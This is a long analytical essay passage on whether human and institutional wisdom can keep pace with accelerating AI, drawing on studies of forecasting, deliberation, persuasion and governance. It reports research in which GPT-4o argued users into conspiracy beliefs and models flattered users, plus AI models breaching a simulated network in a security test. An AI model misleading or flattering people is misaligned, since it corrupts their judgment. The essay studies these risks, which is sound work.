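The wisdom gap argument requires only that power grow faster than wisdom, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. If AI progress doubles in speed and stays at that pace, a parliament that takes eighteen months to pass a law will face as much change in that time as it used to face in three years.

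### Progress where computers can check the answers

Developers can train a model on mathematics or coding problems by having it try each problem many times, marking the answers with a program, and adjusting the model to make correct answers more likely. Nobody has a program that can mark an answer about how much the present generation owes to later generations. Human judges can rate such answers, but they may reward answers that merely sound wise.

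Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that philosophers can keep answering each argument with a counterargument, with no obvious stopping point, whereas a mathematician can usually check a proof much faster than anyone could find it. Dai feared that a civilization with powerful AI might therefore act on mistaken philosophy and waste most of its future.

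Recent progress in mathematics is what this account would predict. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote that month that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. According to the Xena Project, about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check.

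Nobody has posted a similar collection of solved problems in ethics or strategy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI lags in those areas, because philosophers wouldn't agree on which problems were solved. AI could be getting much better at moral reasoning without anyone being able to show it. So there is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at tasks whose results can be checked, but much less evidence about how far its judgment lags.

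Many checkable tasks also make people safer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors, while ordinary testing would find only some of them. Such work used to be so slow that proving the correctness of seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years.

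Attackers have gained too. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

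These results don't show whether attack or defence is ahead, but defence leaves more for people to do. An attacker needs only one way in. The proofs protect only the properties they cover, and some hold only for inputs up to a certain size. Companies must still install the verified software, replace whatever is unverified, and train their staff not to give passwords to strangers. AI can write a proof quickly but can't make a hospital update its computers, so the lag in computer security may be more institutional than technical.

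AI has so far been less useful for work that people do with their hands. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI and some with only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about engineered viruses, because an attacker would need practical skill as well as information.

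The trial's result is limited comfort, because only about one in twenty participants in each group completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025. Such trials take months to run and publish, and by then developers have usually released better models.

### Competition and the time to think

A technical lead gives a developer less time to test new models when everyone speeds up. Suppose a developer's lead is an amount of progress that used to take its closest rival six months. At that pace, the developer could test a new model for up to six months before the rival caught up. If the rival now works twice as fast, the same lead lasts only three months, even though newer models may well need more testing than older ones.

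*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. METR's figures indicate that his own company was speeding up at the time, a contrast Scripps News highlighted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Whatever the company's motives, a developer in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

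Competition also limits the information available to everyone else. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, since publishing the details of an acceleration could spread it. But the redaction also means that legislators have to decide how to respond without seeing the best evidence that a response is needed.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of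 1.3.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate quickly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* that in early December eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, jointly backed the US government's call for a faster move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. But all of them would suffer if existing encryption failed, and none had to give up an advantage over the others. Agreeing to delay their best models would be much harder.

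### Results that few people understand

On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, according to *The age of post-comprehensible AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Computers verified it in a day, but no one, including the mathematician, fully understands how it works, and it could take years before anyone does.

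People used to learn that a theorem was true by following the reasons why. A machine-checked proof can show them that it is true without helping them understand why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to this. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

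Results that nobody understands are more worrying when people intend to use them. A theorem is unlikely to hurt anyone, but suppose that an AI designs a particle that carries a drug into brain cells, and tests show that it works. If scientists don't know why it works, they will lack the foresight that used to come with new power, and will struggle to predict whether a small change would make the particle harmful or whether someone could use the same trick to deliver a poison.

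People have always relied on things they don't understand. Few airline passengers could explain a jet engine, but some engineers can, and investigators can question them after a crash. VandeHei estimates that fewer than a thousand people build the most advanced AI, which leaves everyone else dependent on them to explain what is possible and what is dangerous. Some of his other examples are less convincing. Quantum physics, for instance, had puzzled physicists for about a century before AI was involved.

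The number of results may be as much of a problem as their difficulty. About 400 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came without computer-checkable proofs. If each took a week to check, one expert would need about eight years to check them all. The company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, so people catch some mistakes quickly, but nobody knows how many remain.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a new field called "Machine Hermeneutics", in which people would interpret and explain science done by machines. AI might help with this, but the backlog of unexplained discoveries would keep growing unless explanation sped up as much as discovery, and companies currently have more reason to pay for discoveries than for explanations.

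### Whether governments are keeping up

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to rewrite parts of it to cover general-purpose models. The Commission could not evaluate such models, restrict their sale or fine their developers until 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, which put the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month.

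The United States has acted faster, but its measures are less binding. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. A company that missed these deadlines would risk embarrassment but would not be fined.

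Neither response is slow by historical standards. American states took about half a century to adopt compensation for industrial accidents, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. Five years from proposal to enforceable penalties is quick for a law that covers 27 countries.

As with Ogburn's lags, though, measuring the lag in years can mislead when the technology is speeding up. Regulators who cut their response time from twelve months to six would still go from one model behind to two if the interval between new models fell from twelve months to three.

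An outside review of Anthropic shows how understanding can fall behind AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. If AI progress had doubled in speed, those 113 days would contain more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

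Keeping up would require at least that independent evaluators can finish examining a model before its developer uses it to build the next one, that someone outside the company can stop its use if they find a serious danger, and that defences are in place before attackers have the capabilities they protect against. People can check whether these conditions are met without waiting for a disaster. Voluntary audits with a deadline are a step towards the first, and the Commission's powers partly meet the second, at least for models sold in Europe.

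Encryption comes closest to meeting the condition about defences, because the standards for quantum-resistant methods were ready well before anyone needed them. But in December 2026 the government was still urging organisations to install these methods, and AI companies were warning that there might be less time than people had assumed.

Governments will also need reliable measurements to know how far behind they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. Regulators who base a threshold on such a test may learn little about whether the next model is slightly or far more capable than the last.

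## Whether AI could make people and institutions wiser

AI might also narrow the wisdom gap if it improved people's judgment faster than it increased their power. It could do so by giving wise advice, by helping people reason better for themselves, or by helping groups agree, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to build a flood barrier. The AI might recommend the right barrier while the councillors learn nothing about floods. It might teach them a lot about floods, but they might still disagree because some own the land where the barrier would go. It might also help them all agree to build the barrier in the wrong place.

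### Proposals for wise machines and useful tools

In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, held a competition for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, that they wanted to automate thinking that helps people "take wise actions (whatever that means)". According to *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition drew 90 entries, and the judges gave the top prize to Rudolf Laine.

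Laine contrasted working out an answer afresh with drawing on past thinking, as a cook does when following a recipe that generations have improved. He argued that much wisdom is accumulated in this way, and that such wisdom matters less when the world changes quickly. But his model suggested that accumulated wisdom would not easily become irrelevant. Simple arithmetic shows why. If the amount of thinking done each year grows by 2 percent a year, all past thinking adds up to about 50 years' worth at the current rate. If it grows by 20 percent, the total is only 5 years' worth, but it stays at 5 however long the growth lasts.

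David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, objected that following inherited practices without knowing why they deserve trust is superstition rather than wisdom. He worried that people might trust seemingly deep insights from AI systems without seeing any reasoning behind them.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) centre their proposal on visible reasoning. They think people need wisdom mainly for problems that calculation can't solve, such as choosing between values that have no common scale or planning for a future whose possibilities nobody can list. Wise people handle these problems by managing their own thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. An AI could learn something similar by practising first how to recognise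 when a situation calls for humility, and then how to act humbly.

Johnson and colleagues expect wise AI to be safer and more cooperative, partly because people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. Applying this evidence about humans to machines is a hopeful guess, because an AI could learn to express doubt when appropriate without caring about anyone.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes less ambitious claims about wisdom but proposes specific products. It recommends speeding up the development of AI for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and checking that countries obey treaties. One idea is an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak what it saw. This would ease the inspection problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, but each government would need to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the inspector.

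Forethought thinks developers can bring such tools forward by months or years, for instance by collecting examples of bad decisions to train them on. It also warns that tools for coordination could help a small group take power, or help humanity commit to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

### Forecasts

*Tools & Platforms*, a list of forecasting projects, includes a 2025 comparison of AI and human forecasts on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. Superforecasters beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by a fairly small margin, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). Forecasters would get roughly these scores if they always gave a probability of 72 percent or 68 percent, respectively, to whatever then happened.

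GPT-4.5 is now far behind the best models, so superforecasters may no longer have a lead over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected in October 2025 that AI would match them around late 2026.

Governments would gain more if AI also made their own staff better at forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. People whose assistant used a strong model were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. Even an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident helped. People may have benefited from having more information, whatever the quality of the advice. The experiment measured forecasts people made with the AI's help, but not whether they became better forecasters themselves.

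### Changing what people believe

The best-known evidence that AI can correct people's mistakes comes from a study of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they had given, while others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

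*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern because the authors had found inconsistencies in their data. They say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main analyses of the corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20 percent.

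Later experiments have had similar results. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to an AI about the evidence weakened their belief more than simply being told they were wrong. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them.

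This would be very good news if AI could persuade people only of the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

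| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the instruction, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. People rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, so their impressions were a poor guide to whether the AI had improved their judgment. A correction afterward more than reversed the harm. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

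Telling the AI to be truthful cut the harm by about two-thirds. With that instruction, fewer than 6 percent of the AI's claims for the theories were plainly false, but a misleading case can be built largely from accurate statements. People's beliefs afterward depended mostly on what the researchers had told the AI to argue.

The same difficulty affects experiments on political division. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a study by Walter in which Americans spent six minutes discussing support for Ukraine with GPT-4o, which had instructions and a list of arguments for moving them toward moderate views. Some participants became more moderate, and a weaker effect remained a month later. But moderation isn't always wise. An American abolitionist who adopted a moderate position on slavery in 1850 would have become less wise.

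### Helping groups decide

The "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for statements that people with different opinions can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
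2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, such as 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. The members rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine then revises it.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain, in groups of up to five and rounds of about 15 minutes, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. Discussion without a mediator did not reduce disagreement, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

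A preference of 56 percent is only slightly better than even, but the machine wrote its statements in seconds, and no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. Its designers deliberately did not address whether the opinions were well informed. If all five members of a group believed that vaccines cause autism, the machine could express that false belief very well. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered toward consensus.

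In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates, a task with a right answer. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they could find the best one only by sharing what they knew. In some groups, an AI that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when everyone seemed to be agreeing too soon.

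With the AI, 52 of 92 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 groups without it. This is probably the best evidence so far that AI can improve a group's judgment, although it comes from a single short session. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging better.

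Results were less encouraging when groups had to divide money among charities. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people held five-minute discussions about how to allocate real donations. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, even though quiet members did not participate more.

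The hiring groups had facts to pool, while the charity groups mainly had to weigh one good cause against another. That may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and instructions. Either way, a council that judged its AI facilitator by how fair the meetings felt could easily miss the facilitator's influence on its budget.

### Flattery and lost practice

AI can also worsen people's judgment through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who got advice from a flattering AI about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also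 rated the flattering AI more highly and were keener to use it again.

A company that trains its AI on users' ratings may therefore make it more flattering without meaning to. But flattery varies between models. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test of seven models in which users kept insisting on something false. The models gave in at rates ranging from 0.08 to 12.3 percent, so developers can clearly do a lot to reduce this weakness.

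Better advice can also make people less skilled if they stop practising. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. A few months after, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

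A randomised experiment found a similar problem among people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the others. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code, but they may have been more curious to begin with.

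The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people could lose moral skills in the same way. Like Aristotle, she thought that people learn to be honest, brave or caring through practice, and that machines can take away the occasions for it. A manager who has AI write every difficult apology may never learn how to apologise, and may eventually be unable to tell whether the AI's apologies are any good. Vallor also thought that well-designed technology could strengthen moral skills. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argued that calling AI "superhuman" when it has no empathy or conscious self-reflection encourages people to undervalue their own agency.

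Nobody has yet shown that years of using AI weaken people's moral judgment. The study of flattery comes closest, but it measured people's attitudes just after they used the AI. The research on doctors and programmers makes Vallor's prediction more plausible, since moral judgment probably depends on practice too. Calculators are a reason for some doubt, since many adults have forgotten long division and are no worse off. But calculators are almost always right. Losing moral skills would be more serious because people would still need them to notice when an AI's advice was bad.

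AI may also make people's opinions more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Such similarity is harmless in metaphors, but ministers who all consult similar models in effect share one adviser. There is less evidence that using similar models narrows what people think. In an experiment with 118 people, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, which is a change in style more than in opinion.

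### Checking a wise answer

AI can't reliably supply wisdom unless someone can tell wise answers from foolish ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI the sort of dilemmas psychologists use to score human wisdom, with the details changed so that it can't repeat answers from its training. They point out, however, that an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons. A good test would therefore have to assess the AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion, but the reasoning an AI reports may not be what produced its answer.

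They conclude that tests can't replace experience, so people should bring AI into important roles slowly. This is sensible, but competing companies have strong reasons to ignore it. They also ask how people would recognise an AI that was wiser than they were. A weak chess player can recognise a stronger one by losing to them, but someone who rejects wise advice about a marriage or a war may never find out whether it would have helped.

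Some parts of wisdom are easier to check. Testers can describe a quarrel to an AI from each side in turn and see whether it always supports whoever is asking. They can also put a false figure in a briefing and see whether the AI notices. An AI that failed these tests would clearly be a poor adviser, though passing them wouldn't prove it was wise. AI can help with some of this checking. Tessler and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries.

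### Whether anyone will listen

Good advice is useless if decision-makers don't ask for it or don't follow it. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, officials had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations because they lacked the money, the time or the will.

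Most of the experiments paid people to take part, but outside a study, someone who is sure that the moon landing was a hoax has little reason to spend an evening arguing with a chatbot that disagrees. The research on flattery suggests that many people, given a choice, may pick a chatbot that agrees with them.

Better AI won't necessarily make leaders listen to good advice in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements, such as one to share power after very advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before then. A government that already expected to win would have little reason to sign, however good its advisers were. Forethought therefore recommends preparing important institutions to adopt useful tools quickly, which involves slow, routine work on procurement rules and staff training.

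### Who decides what counts as wise

The people who build a wise AI have to decide what counts as wise, and they may decide badly, which is the bootstrapping problem again. Chris Leong, another winner of the AI Impacts competition, considered training AI to imitate people "the lab considers to be wise". If the lab's staff mistake confidence for wisdom, their AI will give millions of people confident advice that may not be wise.

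Choices that look technical can have the same effect. Before building the Habermas Machine, its designers tried several ways of combining people's preferences. Suppose five people rate two statements from 0 to 10.

| | Ratings | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Statement B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 29 | 5 |

The system chooses A if it maximises the total and B if it protects the least satisfied person. Philosophers have argued for decades about which rule is better, but an engineer has to pick one before the system can run.

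Johnson and colleagues hope to avoid some of these disputes by giving AI good ways of reasoning rather than a fixed set of values. One example is a bias toward inaction when an action might cause harm. But that bias is also a value judgment, because it would count against releasing a risky vaccine even if waiting led to more deaths.

Even builders who are only modestly wise could publish the rules their systems follow, let outsiders test the systems, and let users choose among rival ones. A modest tool that helped people notice its faults would make the next version easier to improve. Faulty advice would be most dangerous if one company or government built the adviser that everyone uses, because nobody would have an independent one to compare it with.

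### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would follow people who make real decisions, such as town councils or hospital boards, for at least a year. Researchers would randomly give some of them AI and others a human facilitator or a good briefing, so that the benefits of extra time or attention weren't mistaken for an effect of the AI. Judges who didn't know which councils had used AI would then look for serious mistakes, such as failing to consider relevant evidence. If 30 percent of councils normally made such a mistake, a trial with about 120 councils in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent.

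The researchers should then take the AI away and test whether the councillors have become better or worse at deciding without it. During the trial, they should have the AI make a few deliberate mistakes, in decisions that can safely be reversed, and count how many the councillors catch. They should also give the same practice case to councils whose AI systems come from different developers. If the councils' decisions differ according to the developer, the AI is steering them.

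Researchers need a standard for judging how AI influences people's views on questions with no agreed answer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public read balanced briefings and discuss policy proposals with each other. It tests whether talking to an AI about the same proposals changes people's views in a similar way. A match would not show that the new views were right, but would suggest that the AI influences people roughly as an informed discussion does.

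Finally, the test should record how many councils kept using an AI after it became optional, and whether they kept the one that had improved their decisions or the one that had praised them.

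## Charges that the argument is elitist and self-serving

People who say that humanity isn't wise enough, like people who try to build a wise AI, have to decide what counts as wise. Many who make this argument are professors at famous universities or executives of AI companies, so some critics suspect them of claiming to know better than everyone else, and others suspect them of seeking money or power.

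### Whose idea of wisdom

Critics who call the wisdom gap argument elitist say that judging humanity to lack wisdom requires a standard of wisdom, and that a small and unusual group has supplied it. They add that people who think they know better tend to claim the right to decide for everyone else. They conclude that the argument encourages rule by the few, whatever its supporters intend.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), who work in the field themselves, make a good case in *Democratising Risk* that scholars of existential risk are an unusual group. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, and find it in the work of both Bostrom and Ord. This approach combines the hope that people will use technology to become more than human, the view that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future often matter most. Few people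 hold all three views. In a survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the view about total well-being.

These values affect what counts as an existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Many people would be quite happy with a future in which humanity lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but invented nothing important. By Bostrom's definition, that future would be an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would be.

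Ord speaks more vaguely of humanity's "potential", and would leave people to work out what that is during the Long Reflection, once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether they have protected their potential until they know what it is, and that deciding which futures are dystopias is already a judgment about values. This is a real difficulty for a plan that postpones philosophy until people are safe. But Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, so their objection hardly affects a wisdom gap argument that is only about extinction. It matters more for Ord's estimate of one in six, which also covers disasters that people would survive.

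Cremer and Kemp are most worried about what governments might do in the name of survival. In Bostrom's scheme of constant surveillance, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and they fear that an aspiring dictator would find such ideas useful. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that use emergency powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Still, it doesn't support the idea that governments should have unrestricted power when they fear a catastrophe.

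The best reply to the charge of elitism is that people can recognise a lack of wisdom without being wise, just as a patient can tell that she is ill without being a doctor. If humanity as a whole is short of wisdom, then professors, presidents and chief executives are probably short of it too, which is a reason not to give any of them unchecked power. Cremer and Kemp themselves want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve proposals for reducing risk before they take effect. They expect a varied group to make fewer mistakes than a uniform group of experts. Someone who accepts the whole wisdom gap argument could support such assemblies as a way of closing the gap.

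Ordinary citizens might be less cautious than Cremer and Kemp expect. They cite surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons, but most of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey preferred a nuclear strike on Iran to an invasion that would kill many American soldiers. Cremer and Kemp could fairly answer that survey respondents haven't discussed the question with anyone. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended strong measures after long discussion, but nobody knows whether an assembly would be as careful during a war.

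Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes a similar case for democracy in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He argues that if AI is going to transform everyone's life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He is unconvinced by the reply that AI is too complicated for most voters and that competition will keep the experts honest. He has also proposed limiting AI to safe uses for now. Gans, also an economist, objects that this would leave experiments with AI in the hands of a few people. Even a rule meant to protect the public from powerful companies can therefore make the technology more exclusive.

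### Who "humanity" is

Statements about what humanity has done with its power can make it sound as if everyone shared in the decision to build hydrogen bombs. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and in the United States one person can order their use. President Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later seventy million people would be dead. Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are.

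Acemoglu similarly responds to complaints that AI systems don't follow human objectives by asking "Which humans? Whose objectives?", since the leaders of AI companies don't want the same things as American workers or people in poor countries. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson also warns that AI could concentrate power across the world and so undermine important political institutions.

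These critics can argue that a few states and companies hold the dangerous power, keep most of the benefits and impose most of the risk on others. The problem would then be a lack of control over those states and companies. Most people might already be wise enough, but a farmer in Malawi, for example, has no influence over the American nuclear arsenal.

Suppose the directors of a company are considering a project that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make them very rich. Some people would accept a 1 percent chance of their own death for that much money. But the directors would also be imposing that risk on eight billion other people, for an expected loss of 80 million lives. They may already understand these odds, in which case better forecasts would not change their minds, but a law might.

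Holding the powerful to account seems unlikely to remove the danger, so this criticism probably doesn't replace the wisdom gap argument. Two governments that answered to their own voters could still end up in an arms race, because neither would answer to the other's voters. Carbon emissions come partly from billions of people heating their homes and driving to work. Danger can even arise without anyone powerful or reckless. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe researchers who don't know each other and whose work is harmless on its own but dangerous in combination.

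The objection is better understood as an improvement to the institutional version of the argument, because a society that can't restrain its largest companies has too little civilizational wisdom. The objection identifies who needs to act differently, and Allport criticized Ogburn's theory of lag for failing to do this.

It also changes the remedy. People who blame a general lack of wisdom may want to fund moral philosophy, public education or wiser AI, but all of these could succeed without affecting the directors in the example. Those who instead blame unaccountable power will want inspectors who can stop a project, courts that can punish the directors, and protection for employees who report them. If the critics are right about even half of the danger, supporters of the wisdom gap argument should probably put much more of their effort into such measures.

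### What the people who warn stand to gain

Scholars who warn about existential risk often depend on rich donors. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given $196 million for work on AI risks, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. Scholars who said the danger was small would presumably find this money harder to get.

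Ord is unlikely to have written his book for money, however. According to The New York Review of Books, he gave the advance and royalties to charities that protect humanity's long-term future, and he has pledged to live on £18,000 a year and give away the rest. He could still want influence, as most authors do. Researchers also don't always agree with the donors who support their field. Kemp has worked at a Cambridge research centre that a technology millionaire co-founded, and he still criticised the field for depending on such people.

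The suspicion is more serious when it concerns AI companies. Acemoglu wrote in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024) that some of the talk about superintelligence is hype, which helps the industry attract talent and investment. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The software engineer Ian Duncan argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

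Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that a company which frightens politicians invites regulation. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, which would be odd for a company that profits from fear. This reply is fairly good, but danger isn't a selling point for cigarettes as it can be for AI, because a company that calls its AI dangerously capable is also telling customers and investors that it is capable. One of the paper's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so the paper isn't entirely disinterested.

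A motive to exaggerate can't make a claim false. If a company would profit from warning that its AI is dangerous, the profit doesn't affect how dangerous the AI is. But the warning should be less persuasive to anyone who can't examine the AI for themselves.

Suppose you think a new AI model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and then someone warns you that it is. The table gives invented probabilities that different people would issue this warning.

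| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is safe | Chance it is dangerous, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that profits from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An outsider with nothing to gain or lose | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| An employee who may lose a job by speaking | 30% | 1% | 77% |

The company's warning is weak evidence because the company would probably have given it anyway. The employee is much less likely to speak up, so a warning from the employee is stronger evidence. Duncan makes a similar point in the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem".

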